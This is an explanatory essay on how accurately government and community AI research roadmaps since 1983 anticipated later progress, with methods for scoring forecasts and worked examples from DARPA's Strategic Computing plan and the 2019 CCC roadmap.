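# How well past government and community AI research roadmaps anticipated what happened

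## What the roadmaps were, and what happened afterwards

An AI research roadmap is a published plan that names directions for artificial intelligence research and, in some cases, results expected by a certain date. Governments have issued such plans since the early 1980s, and groups of researchers have written their own. American roadmaps include a military programme set out in 1983 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, and a 2016 federal plan that officials revised in 2019 and 2023. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan in 2017. Over the same four decades, AI went from programs built from hand-written rules to very large systems that learn from data. People who plan AI safety research today face much the same task as these earlier planners, and can see from the roadmaps how those planners fared.

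The word "roadmap" came from industry. Robert Galvin ran the electronics company Motorola when roadmapping took hold there, and later urged scientists to adopt it. Galvin (1998), in *Science Roadmaps*, described the process as "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry", drawn from the knowledge and imagination of the people who drive the field. Planners have since used the word loosely, both for engineering charts with a date on every box and for lists of funding priorities with no dates.

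### Plans, forecasts and pledges

Most roadmaps mix statements about what to fund, what will happen and what someone will spend. According to the management scholar J. Scott Armstrong (*Strategic Planning and Forecasting Fundamentals*, 1983), advocates of formal planning held that an organisation does better if it can forecast its environment, anticipate problems and then develop plans to respond. On that view, a forecast of what will happen is an input to the plan for what to fund. If the forecast is wrong, the plan may fail, or it may be robust enough to work anyway.

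The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) is almost entirely a plan rather than a forecast. The Council coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, and its document lists seven strategies, including long-term research, safety and security, shared datasets and workforce training. Each agency sets its own research agenda within them. A plan can't turn out to be false as a forecast can, but agencies could follow it faithfully and still find that they had chosen the wrong priorities.

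The roadmaps often made forecasts in passing. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) stated in a page of definitions that AI systems would still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" at the end of its 20 years. The 2016 federal plan presented its forecasts as a list of assumptions: AI would become more sophisticated and more widespread, its effects on employment and security would grow, industry would invest more, and demand for experts would rise. The plan also assumed that companies would keep neglecting some important research because no single company could capture the benefit.

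A pledge commits an agency to spending money, which it can do even if the machines it hoped for are never built or are built elsewhere. In September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced that it would invest more than $2 billion over several years in existing and new programmes, under a campaign called AI Next. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) estimated that the first five years of the programme it proposed would cost about $600 million. It gave yearly figures only for 1984 to 1986, which add up to $295 million, and made funding for later years depend on progress. The defence publication War on the Rocks puts DARPA's spending on the programme between 1983 and 1993 at over $1 billion.

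Some statements are hard to sort this way. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version of the State Council's plan, gives targets for China's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. A government can help meet such a target by subsidising companies or buying their products, so the target is partly a forecast and partly a promise. Whether the target is met also depends a good deal on which companies the statisticians count as "core".

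Roadmaps can contain both tasks and forecasts, which have to be judged differently. The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 a roadmap, and the plan consists almost entirely of tasks for federal agencies. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the status of its 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. The administration had completed a public administrative output for seven and partly implemented 54; work continued on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Those counts measure whether officials carried out the listed tasks. Judging whether the tasks suited the direction AI was taking requires finding the forecasts.

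### Who wrote them, and for whom

The Strategic Computing document argued for a new programme to the people in Washington whose support it needed. DARPA proposed to build "machine intelligence" by aiming at three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle. Its summary promised a "substantial return on invested resources". Other countries had similar ambitions. In 1982, Japan's trade ministry had begun its ten-year Fifth Generation project to develop computers built for logical reasoning. *A new generation in computing* (1983), a survey in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, covered research efforts in the United States, Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe.

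AI Next was a much less substantial publication, an announcement with a list of topics. DARPA presented it as the start of a "third wave" of AI. It described the first wave as hand-written rules and the second as systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. It said third-wave systems would adapt to new situations and explain their results.

Civil servants wrote the federal plans. A task force with members from the National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Security Agency, DARPA and other agencies received orders to write the first one in June 2016 and published it in October. The plan was written for the agencies themselves, which had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research the year before. The task force had orders to concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest, so if the plan says little about a subject, the task force may still have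 thought it important but left it out because companies were already funding it heavily.

The National Science and Technology Council requested public comments before publishing its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). None of the nearly 50 responses asked the Council to drop a strategy, so it kept all seven existing strategies and added one on partnerships with industry and universities. The Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed those eight and added a ninth on international collaboration. The White House called for a new edition of the plan in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

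Academics dominated the 20-year roadmap. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which promotes computing research in the United States, organised it with the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, then the society's president and president-elect, led the work. Ninety-one researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations took part in three workshops between November 2018 and January 2019, and more than 500 people attended a meeting on the preliminary version. The CCC's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (2019) put the number of contributors at over 100.

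The workshop participants wrote milestones (stated results with a date or number of years) for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, leading to "stretch goals" at 20. They also asked the federal government for national research centres with ten-year funding for about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students. Researchers like them would have received much of that money, which gave them a reason to stress problems that needed long academic research, though it doesn't make their technical judgement wrong. DARPA's officials had a similar interest in 1983.

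The Chinese plan came from the top of government and set goals for the whole country, including industry and the armed forces. The industry ministry followed in December 2017 with a three-year action plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. A year later, the European Commission and EU member states agreed on a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, mainly to align national strategies and raise investment.

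The table sets the documents side by side. Its last column shows which of them attached dates to results.

| Year | Document | Author | Purpose | Horizon | Dated milestones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Fifth Generation project | Japan's trade ministry | Computers built for logical reasoning | 10 years | Yes, in phases |
| 1983 | Strategic Computing | DARPA | Machine intelligence for defence | About 10 years | Yes, in timelines in the appendices |
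| 2016 | National AI R&D Strategic Plan | National Science and Technology Council | Priorities for federal research money | Open | No |
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council of China, translated by DigiChina | Make China the world's main centre of AI innovation | 2030 | Yes, for 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
| 2017 | Three-Year Action Plan | China's industry ministry, translated by DigiChina | Develop the AI industry | 2020 | Yes, for 2020 |
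| 2018 | AI Next | DARPA | Start a "third wave" of AI | "Multi-year" | No |
| 2018 | Coordinated Plan on AI | European Commission and member states | Align strategies, raise investment | 2020 and the decade after | For spending and activities |
| 2019 | National AI R&D Strategic Plan, update | National Science and Technology Council | As in 2016, plus partnerships | Open | No |
| 2019 | 20-Year Community Roadmap | Gil and Selman | Research agenda and a case for funding | 20 years | Yes, at 5, 10 and 15 years |
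| 2023 | National AI R&D Strategic Plan, update | National Science and Technology Council | As in 2019, plus international collaboration | Open | No |

### What happened, 1983 to 2026

In 1983 the most admired AI programs were expert systems. A programmer interviewed a specialist and turned the specialist's reasoning into "if-then" rules for a computer to apply. DARPA gave the example of rules describing how a person finds the way through a city with a map and landmarks. Companies bought expert systems through the mid-1980s, and some were worth the cost. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one to configure customers' orders. But people had to write and maintain every rule by hand, and the programs failed outside their narrow subjects. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in 2016 that they had "no ability to learn or to deal with uncertainty". The market for the specialised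 computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and funding shrank.

Machine learning took over gradually during the 1990s and 2000s. Its most successful form uses a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. To train the network, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error, adjusts the strength of each connection slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Computing power, the amount of arithmetic that the available chips can do, limits how large a network can be and how much data it can be trained on.

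In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with many layers in the ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring. Each entry had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. All five of the Toronto network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of photographs, against 26.2% for the best rival. "Deep learning", the name for methods that use many-layered networks, soon dominated speech recognition and translation as well. In March 2016, seven months before the first federal plan, a Google DeepMind program that combined deep learning with search beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

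Researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design, in June 2017, a month before the Chinese plan appeared. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which lets engineers spread its training across many chips, and it learns how strongly each word bears on the others. It became the basis of the modern language model, a neural network trained to predict text. By 2020, as evidence grew that language models improved in a regular way with more connections and more data, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable connections, nearly 3,000 times as many as the Toronto network. GPT-3 could translate and answer questions after being given a few examples, though nobody had programmed it to do either.

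Most of the public first encountered the technology in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chat assistant ChatGPT. The first roadmap to follow was the federal update of May 2023, in which the National Science and Technology Council included the risks of "generative AI", systems that produce text, images or other content, in its summary of the first strategy. From 2024 developers trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. They also built AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision, such as searching the web or writing and running code.

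By December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. Chinese laboratories are some months behind and release many of their models for anyone to download. The Wilson Center lists several of these that the US government's testing centre has evaluated, one of them for its ability to help with cyberattacks. According to the Wilson Center, participants in White House talks in March 2026 recalled Anthropic's leaders calling the company's new system an "unstoppable weapon". Three months later the government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the system because Anthropic's partners had reported ways around its safeguards.

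## How to turn a roadmap into claims that can be marked

To get a result that somebody else can check, rather than a rough impression of how well the planners did, a marker has to work in a fixed order. The marker first extracts the roadmap's statements about the future, discards those too vague to be proved wrong, and decides what would count as fulfilment before looking at what happened. The marker then scores the remaining statements, giving partial credit to forecasts that partly came true. Finally, the marker lists important developments that the planners never mentioned and compares the score with what a simple rule would have achieved.

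A study of military technology forecasts is a good model for most of this. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked senior army scientists to mark forecasts that other people had written in the 1990s about the year 2020. Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Philip Perconti its director, so both had a professional interest in whether long-range forecasts help in deciding what research to fund.

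### Extracting statements and discarding some

Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. They dropped any that gave few technical details or no clear date, including a 1992 assessment that they thought prescient. Five sources remained: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an army study group, and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They left out phrases like "growing role of information", which nothing in 2020 could have proved wrong.

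Vagueness is often hard to spot. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and found many that seemed precise until someone tried to mark them. One, made in 1964, was that a central data store with "wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

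Hedged statements need a rule too. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned, used a written lexicon. It counted statements with "will", "likely" or "probably" as predictions and excluded those with "may" or "could", which it took to mean roughly even odds. Kott and Perconti instead removed the hedges. When an author had written that a technology was possible by 2020 if research went well, they marked the statement as a claim that the technology would exist by then. This put O'Hanlon at a disadvantage, who had discussed the uncertainties at length and supplied more of the statements than anyone else.

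Planners hedge a great deal. Dropping every hedged statement may leave little to mark, but ignoring the hedges attributes claims to planners that they never made. Recording each hedge beside its claim takes little effort and lets readers see which marks depend on it. Roadmaps from public bodies probably need this more than most. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others, though they succeeded about as often.

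### Deciding what counts as fulfilment

A technology can be ready without anybody using it. Futurists of the 1960s expected automated grocery and department stores. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay wrote that engineers could now build them, "but we don't want them". Anyone marking a roadmap has to decide beforehand whether such a forecast counts as a success.

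Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as fulfilled if the technology had reached level 8 on the Pentagon's 9-level scale of technology readiness, which means engineers have built the actual system and shown in tests that it works. Level 9 requires success in real missions, and they didn't want a forecaster's score to depend on whether a war had broken out. They also accepted a system that was on sale or that an armed force was using experimentally. The system could be in any technologically developed country.

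Ten assessors marked the statements. All were civilian army employees with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. They worked independently and could skip statements outside their fields, but every statement got at least four assessments, for a total of 637. Each mark was 0 (not true at all), about a quarter, a half, about three quarters or 1 (entirely true). Nearly everyone who marked the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors gave it a half. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

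### Three accuracy figures from one set of forecasts

The average mark was 0.76. Kott and Perconti then counted the statements that scored at least 0.5, and found 66 of the 81 (0.81). Finally, they counted the statements about areas where research had advanced significantly and was still receiving funding, and found at least 72 (0.89).

The figures rise because the questions get easier. A half-true forecast adds half a point to the average but counts in full among the 66. A forecast can be among the 72 even if the machine it described does not exist, and at least six of those 72 must have scored below a half. Kott and Perconti offered the 0.89 as evidence that the forecasts had pointed research managers in the right direction. Whether a research plan did this is a reasonable question, but the answer is partly circular when a funding agency wrote the plan, because the agency can keep a direction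 active simply by continuing to fund it.

Accuracy differed greatly by subject. The 38 statements about information technologies (sensing, command and control, cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical ones (weapons, protection, vehicles and aircraft) averaged 0.65. The assessors gave a mark of at least a half to 36 of the 38 and 30 of the 43, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in 200 tries. Statements about weapons fired at visible targets scored worst, at 0.50, partly because the nine included two contradictory pairs, in which one author expected laser weapons or electromagnetic guns and another ruled them out. If one statement in each pair was right, removing all four would raise the physical average only to about 0.67, so the pairs explain little of the gap between physical and information technologies.

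It would be a stretch to expect AI roadmaps to score well just because AI is an information technology. Most of the successful forecasts concerned sensors, networks and drones, which were built from components that were already getting better and cheaper in the 1990s. Those forecasts are weaker evidence about forecasting an ability that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Why other studies found much lower accuracy

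Fye and colleagues found much lower success rates when they marked technology forecasts for the Pentagon's research office. Kott and Perconti report that the rate was about 38 to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the definition of success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020. The forecast is 25 years long, so the window runs from the middle of 2012 to the middle of 2027. If the weapon was ready in 2010, the forecast fails under this rule, but Kott and Perconti would have given it full marks because they never marked a forecast down for being too cautious.

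Mullins recorded separately whether each event had happened at all, which shows how much the date matters within one set of forecasts. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 236 (56%) had come true at some point, but only 152 (36%) had done so within the 30% window. Mullins also found that success rates did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. Forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years all succeeded between 33% and 37% of the time, so the 14% does not apply to long forecasts in general.

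In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002) marked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight experts rated each forecast "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?". A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45 of the 100 did.

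Forecasts about computers and communication again stood out, at about 80% correct, against less than about 50% in every other field. Albright, quoted by Kott and Perconti, suggested that computing and communications were already improving steadily and falling in cost in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Kay drew a similar lesson from the Hudson Institute's work, that someone who projected the pace of the 1960s forward would have overestimated progress in transport, materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

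| Study | Forecasts marked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, made in the 1990s for 2020 | System tested, on sale or in use by 2020; partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts of various lengths | Event within 30% of the forecast length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 on technology, population, economics and other subjects, ten years or longer | Same 30% rule | 36% |
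| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average panel rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |

These percentages don't show whether the forecasters were as accurate as they expected to be. A 45% success rate would be respectable for forecasts made with 50% confidence, but Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. Roadmap writers seldom state odds, so readers can rarely test their confidence this way.

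### Omissions and simple baselines

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone in their sources predicting them, which they called a "profound limitation". They considered failing to predict a technology just as serious as making a false prediction, because an army that fails to foresee a new weapon can suffer a catastrophic surprise. Without that count, a forecaster could score 100% on a list of safe predictions despite missing the most important development.

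To find omissions, a marker needs a list of important developments from another source, preferably drawn up before the marker rereads the roadmap. The marker then searches the roadmap for each one. The result is a list rather than a percentage, because there is no fixed number of developments a planner could have mentioned. Some omissions may also be deliberate, such as the subjects that the 2016 federal plan left to industry.

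A score also means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Mullins compared the results with random guessing, assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The 30% rule gives a forecast of *t* years a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years, so a random guess has a (1 + 0.6*t*)/59 chance of being right. That is 17% (10/59) for a 15-year forecast and 32% (19/59) for a 30-year one. The average for forecasts of one to 36 years is 21%. It would be 1.6% if the forecaster had to name the exact year, and 60% if the window on either side were as long as the forecast itself.

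Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, well above the 21% baseline. Those from expert panels succeeded 17% of the time, no better than guessing, though all of them came from a single 1964 report. Muehlhauser did not find the baseline convincing. One obvious weakness is that it assumes the predicted event will happen sometime in the 59 years, and many predicted inventions never arrive.

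Muehlhauser would rather compare forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a simple extension of the existing trend. Extending a trend has worked at least once in AI. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). But most roadmap milestones concern abilities for which nobody was keeping such a record.

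### Three marks for each milestone

It helps to give each milestone a capability mark for whether the predicted ability arrived, a route mark for whether researchers achieved it in the predicted way, and a timing ratio. A single mark would not show when planners were right about the ability but wrong about the route, in which case they may have funded the wrong work.

The **capability mark** runs from 0 to 1 and records whether the predicted ability exists, whatever technique is used. Kott and Perconti's steps of about a quarter work well, as does their practice of accepting a system from any country. For software, a sensible test is whether the public can use or buy it.

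The **route mark** also runs from 0 to 1, and records whether the ability arrived through the technical means the planners named. If they named none, the claim gets no route mark.

The **timing ratio** is the years a milestone took divided by the years forecast. A ratio of 1 means the milestone arrived on time, 0.5 means it took half as long as expected, and 2 means it took twice as long. Fye and colleagues' 30% rule corresponds to a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

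A milestone that nobody has reached has only a minimum ratio. By December 2026, 7.3 years had passed since August 2019, so a five-year milestone set in August 2019 and still unmet would have a ratio of at least 1.47. An unmet 15-year milestone from the same month would have a ratio of at least 0.49, which is of little use because the milestone could still be reached early. Among long-range milestones from recent roadmaps, only those reached early have an exact ratio so far, and averaging those alone would make the planners look more cautious than they were.

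### Working the marks on three milestones about conversation

The CCC's 20-year roadmap, published on August 6, 2019, has three milestones that suit this treatment. Gil and Selman listed them under the heading "Enabling Natural Interaction":

- Within 5 years, AI systems would hold an extended dialogue on a single topic.
- Within 10 years, they would hold extended, personalised dialogues on a single topic, using context.
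- Within 15 years, they would "shift topics" and "return to previous dialogs", keeping track of the state of the conversation and of what the participants intended.

The roadmap's contributors also had views about methods. They complained that the voice assistants of 2019 relied on special-purpose data structures, built one subject at a time, and that researchers still lacked a practical way to represent the meaning of what people say. They expected personalisation to come from understanding context and from explicit models of users, including how users think.

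OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, 3.32 years after the roadmap. OpenAI (2022) described it as able to answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. That meets the five-year milestone, so the capability mark is 1, and the timing ratio is 3.32/5, or 0.66. ChatGPT kept track of a conversation by feeding the text so far into a language model before each reply. The network forms some internal representation of meaning, but it learns this from data, and nobody built a model of the user. A route mark of 0.25 therefore seems generous enough.

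For personalised dialogue, the date depends on what counts as "personalised". From ChatGPT's first day, users could tell it about themselves within a single conversation, which gives a ratio of 3.32/10, or 0.33. A stricter marker might require the system to know the user already. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the company began testing a memory feature with a small share of users on February 13, 2024, and opened it to free and paying users on September 5. The wider release came 5.08 years after the roadmap, for a ratio of 0.51. The stored notes amount to a crude model of the user, so the route mark rises to 0.5.

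The date for the 15-year milestone depends on what "previous dialogs" means. If it means earlier parts of the same conversation, ChatGPT could return to them at its release, 3.32 years after the roadmap, and the ratio is 3.32/15, or 0.22. If it means separate conversations, the right date is April 10, 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. That was 5.68 years after the roadmap, and the ratio is 5.68/15, or 0.38. Willison (2025), an independent account by a software developer, gives the same date and notes that only paying customers had the feature at first.

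The stricter reading fits the surrounding text better, since the contributors wrote about long-term interactions and remembering previous ones. A strict marker might also withhold part of the capability mark because they gave no test for tracking a participant's intentions.

| Forecast | Timing ratio, loose reading | Timing ratio, strict reading | Capability mark | Route mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
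| 5 years: extended dialogue on one topic | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 years: personalised dialogue | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 15 years: shifting topics, returning to earlier dialogues | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.5 |

On either reading, the two longer milestones took about half the forecast time or less. The choice of scoring rule affects the result far more than the choice of reading. All three forecasts succeeded under Kott and Perconti's test because each ability existed before its deadline, but all three failed under Fye and colleagues' test because the abilities came too early. The five-year milestone missed that test's window by only about two months.

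### How marking goes wrong

Everyone who marks a 2019 roadmap now has used a chat assistant, and so can easily read "extended dialog" as describing one. This hindsight bias can also lead markers to interpret bad forecasts too generously. Mullins's researchers found a 1964 prediction that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. They assumed that they must be misreading the forecast. That charitable assumption may be right, but it means the marker supplies part of the prediction. It is safer to define the test from the roadmap's own text before looking for a system that passes, and to publish both results where the wording allows two readings.

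Hindsight can also bias the choice of baseline. A forecast of "five years" for all three conversation milestones would have had timing ratios of 0.66, 1.02 and 1.14 on the strict reading, easily beating the CCC's experts on the two longer-term milestones. But nobody had proposed that rule in 2019, and it looks good only because we now know the answers.

Selective quotation is an older problem. Muehlhauser noticed that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient examples, while sceptics list a few embarrassing ones. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's predictions of 50 years earlier as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti could find no one who had counted how many were right. The conversation milestones are also a selection. They are easy to date and came true, while other milestones in the same roadmap are hard to date and did not come true, so the conversation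 milestones are weak evidence of the roadmap's overall accuracy. The only protection against selective quotation is to extract every statement and report how many were discarded.

Funding conditions also make milestones hard to mark. Gil and Selman wrote that the whole programme would need "substantial, sustained federal investment" for 20 years. Read strictly, their milestones predict what researchers would achieve if the government paid. If neither the money nor the ability arrives, the forecast is untested. Kott and Perconti would drop the condition and give a 0, but it seems fairer to leave such a milestone unmarked and record why. By contrast, a company reached the conversation milestones without the programme that the roadmap called for. Those milestones keep their marks for capability, but the roadmap was wrong that this ability needed the programme.

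Finally, a plan can change what it predicts. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was growing along a regular curve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the curve predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it in a formal roadmap. Chipmakers then had a shared schedule to meet, which is part of why "Moore's law" stayed accurate. A marker can check for this effect by asking who built the predicted technology, who funded it, and whether the builders were following the plan. A high mark for capability with a low mark for route is some evidence that they weren't.

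The forecaster John Vanston argues in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often never come true, because decision makers act to prevent what they were warned about. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise says that a forecast need not be accurate to succeed. This matters most for predictions of harm, where a failed forecast may be the result everyone wanted. But a marker should ask for evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action made a difference, because otherwise any false alarm could be counted as a prevented disaster.

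## DARPA's plans of 1983 and 2018

DARPA published its Strategic Computing plan in October 1983 and announced AI Next in September 2018. The earlier plan is much easier to assess because it gave specific vocabulary sizes, vehicle speeds, and processor counts, and the years in which DARPA expected them. AI Next had no dated milestones, so we can only assess whether the kind of AI DARPA described has arrived, and how researchers got there.

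### The design of Strategic Computing

DARPA planned the programme in layers. The bottom layer consisted of microchips, computer networks and a service to manufacture researchers' experimental designs. Engineers would use these to build parallel computers, in which many processors work on one problem at once. The next layer held general abilities: vision, speech recognition, understanding of written language, and expert systems. The self-driving vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the naval battle manager sat at the top. Each layer set requirements for the one beneath. For instance, the vehicle had to see, which required a faster computer, which in turn required better chips.

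The vehicle shows how DARPA got its numbers. A university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. DARPA estimated that moving at walking pace would take about 1,000 times more computing speed. But it wanted the vehicle to reach 60 km/h, or a metre every 0.06 seconds, which would take about 15,000 times more speed, even before allowing for scenery more complicated than a corridor. DARPA estimated that vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional machines could run 30 to 40 million. Elsewhere in the plan, it put the long-range requirement at a trillion. The computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

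DARPA expected navigation to require an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rule applications a second. Existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 applications a second. DARPA estimated its requirements by scaling up from laboratory experiments, and so assumed that the same methods would work outdoors with more rules and a faster computer.

The dates in the 1983 plan were shaped partly by the need to win funding. *Strategic Computing*, a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002), describes a disagreement between Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director. Kahn wanted to fund a broad base of technology and see what applications became possible. Cooper had to get the money from Congress and insisted on particular machines with a timetable. Clinton Kelly, who planned the applications, asked vision researchers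 what they could deliver and when, thought their answers too cautious, and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that the researchers still thought too hard. Failure to meet the vehicle's later milestones therefore reflects more on the managers' ambition than on the experts' forecasts.

The speech targets were the most precise. DARPA set four, by US fiscal year, which ends in September:

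- 1986: 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise.
- 1988: sentences using a 1,000-word vocabulary, in low noise, from a system that adapts to the speaker.
- 1989: 200 words of connected speech from any speaker, in severe noise and under high stress, as in a fighter cockpit.
- 1992: sentences using a 10,000-word vocabulary, with natural grammar, from any speaker, in moderate noise.

The Good Science Project, an American organisation that studies how governments fund research, gives the cockpit target as 500 words. The higher figure doesn't change the plan's mark, because the programme had not reached 200 words by the deadline.

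DARPA also wanted expert systems with 30,000 rules, general-purpose machines with 1,000 processors, and a signal-processing computer capable of a trillion operations a second by the end of the decade.

### What happened to the vehicle

The autonomous land vehicle had to pass a new demonstration every year. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) lists the goals as they stood in the programme's second year. Information about the outcomes comes mostly from the Good Science Project.

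| Year | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km on a paved road at up to 10 km/h | Passed |
| 1986 | 5 km on a road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | Passed |
| 1987 | 5 km across open desert at up to 5 km/h, on a route it planned | First extended cross-country drive |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | DARPA cancelled the project in April |
| 1989 | 20 km across desert with obstacles at up to 10 km/h | Not attempted |
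| 1990 | 20 km through woods, and 50 km on roads at up to 50 km/h | Not attempted |

The contractor, Martin Marietta, built an eight-wheeled vehicle with a video camera and a laser range finder. Software looked for the edges of the road in each image, worked out where they lay in three dimensions, and plotted a path between them. By the end of 1985 the vehicle had covered 5 km at 10 km/h. Leighty and Lane reported that the software took 1.75 seconds to find the road in an image. A vehicle at that speed travels almost 5 metres in that time.

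The vehicle passed its demonstrations, but it behaved differently from one day to the next as shadows, light and the condition of the road changed. One of its methods treated the ground as flat. The obstacle-avoidance software worked on the test road but not in a parking lot, according to Roland and Shiman. Engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time to try the riskier software that university researchers were writing for the programme.

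The vehicle got further than its reputation suggests. In the summer of 1987 it drove off-road on a route it had chosen, going around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops. That November a panel met to consider the next phase. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told the panel that the project was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin Marietta was looking for existing techniques to get through each test. DARPA dropped the milestones, kept the vehicle for a while as a test bed that few researchers wanted, and cancelled it the following spring. The Army, the intended customer, had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. The first phase had cost over $13 million.

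Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built its own test van, the Navlab, with money from another DARPA office. Researchers could run it at walking pace or slower while they tried new ideas. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, trained a small neural network to steer the Navlab from examples of a person driving, whereas the 1983 plan had envisioned thousands of hand-written rules.

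### The pilot's assistant and the battle manager

The Pilot's Associate consisted of five expert systems, one each for mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics, and communication with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version in a simulator. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but the computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes.

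Lockheed expected faster computers to fix that, and they probably would have. Two other problems had less to do with speed. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot could get conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers responded with a diagram of plans and goals that the software could use to infer what the pilot was trying to do. The Good Science Project counts this as a useful result. The software also could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would leave the aircraft. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, two Air Force officers who ran the project, wrote in 1991 that it "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". The software never went into service.

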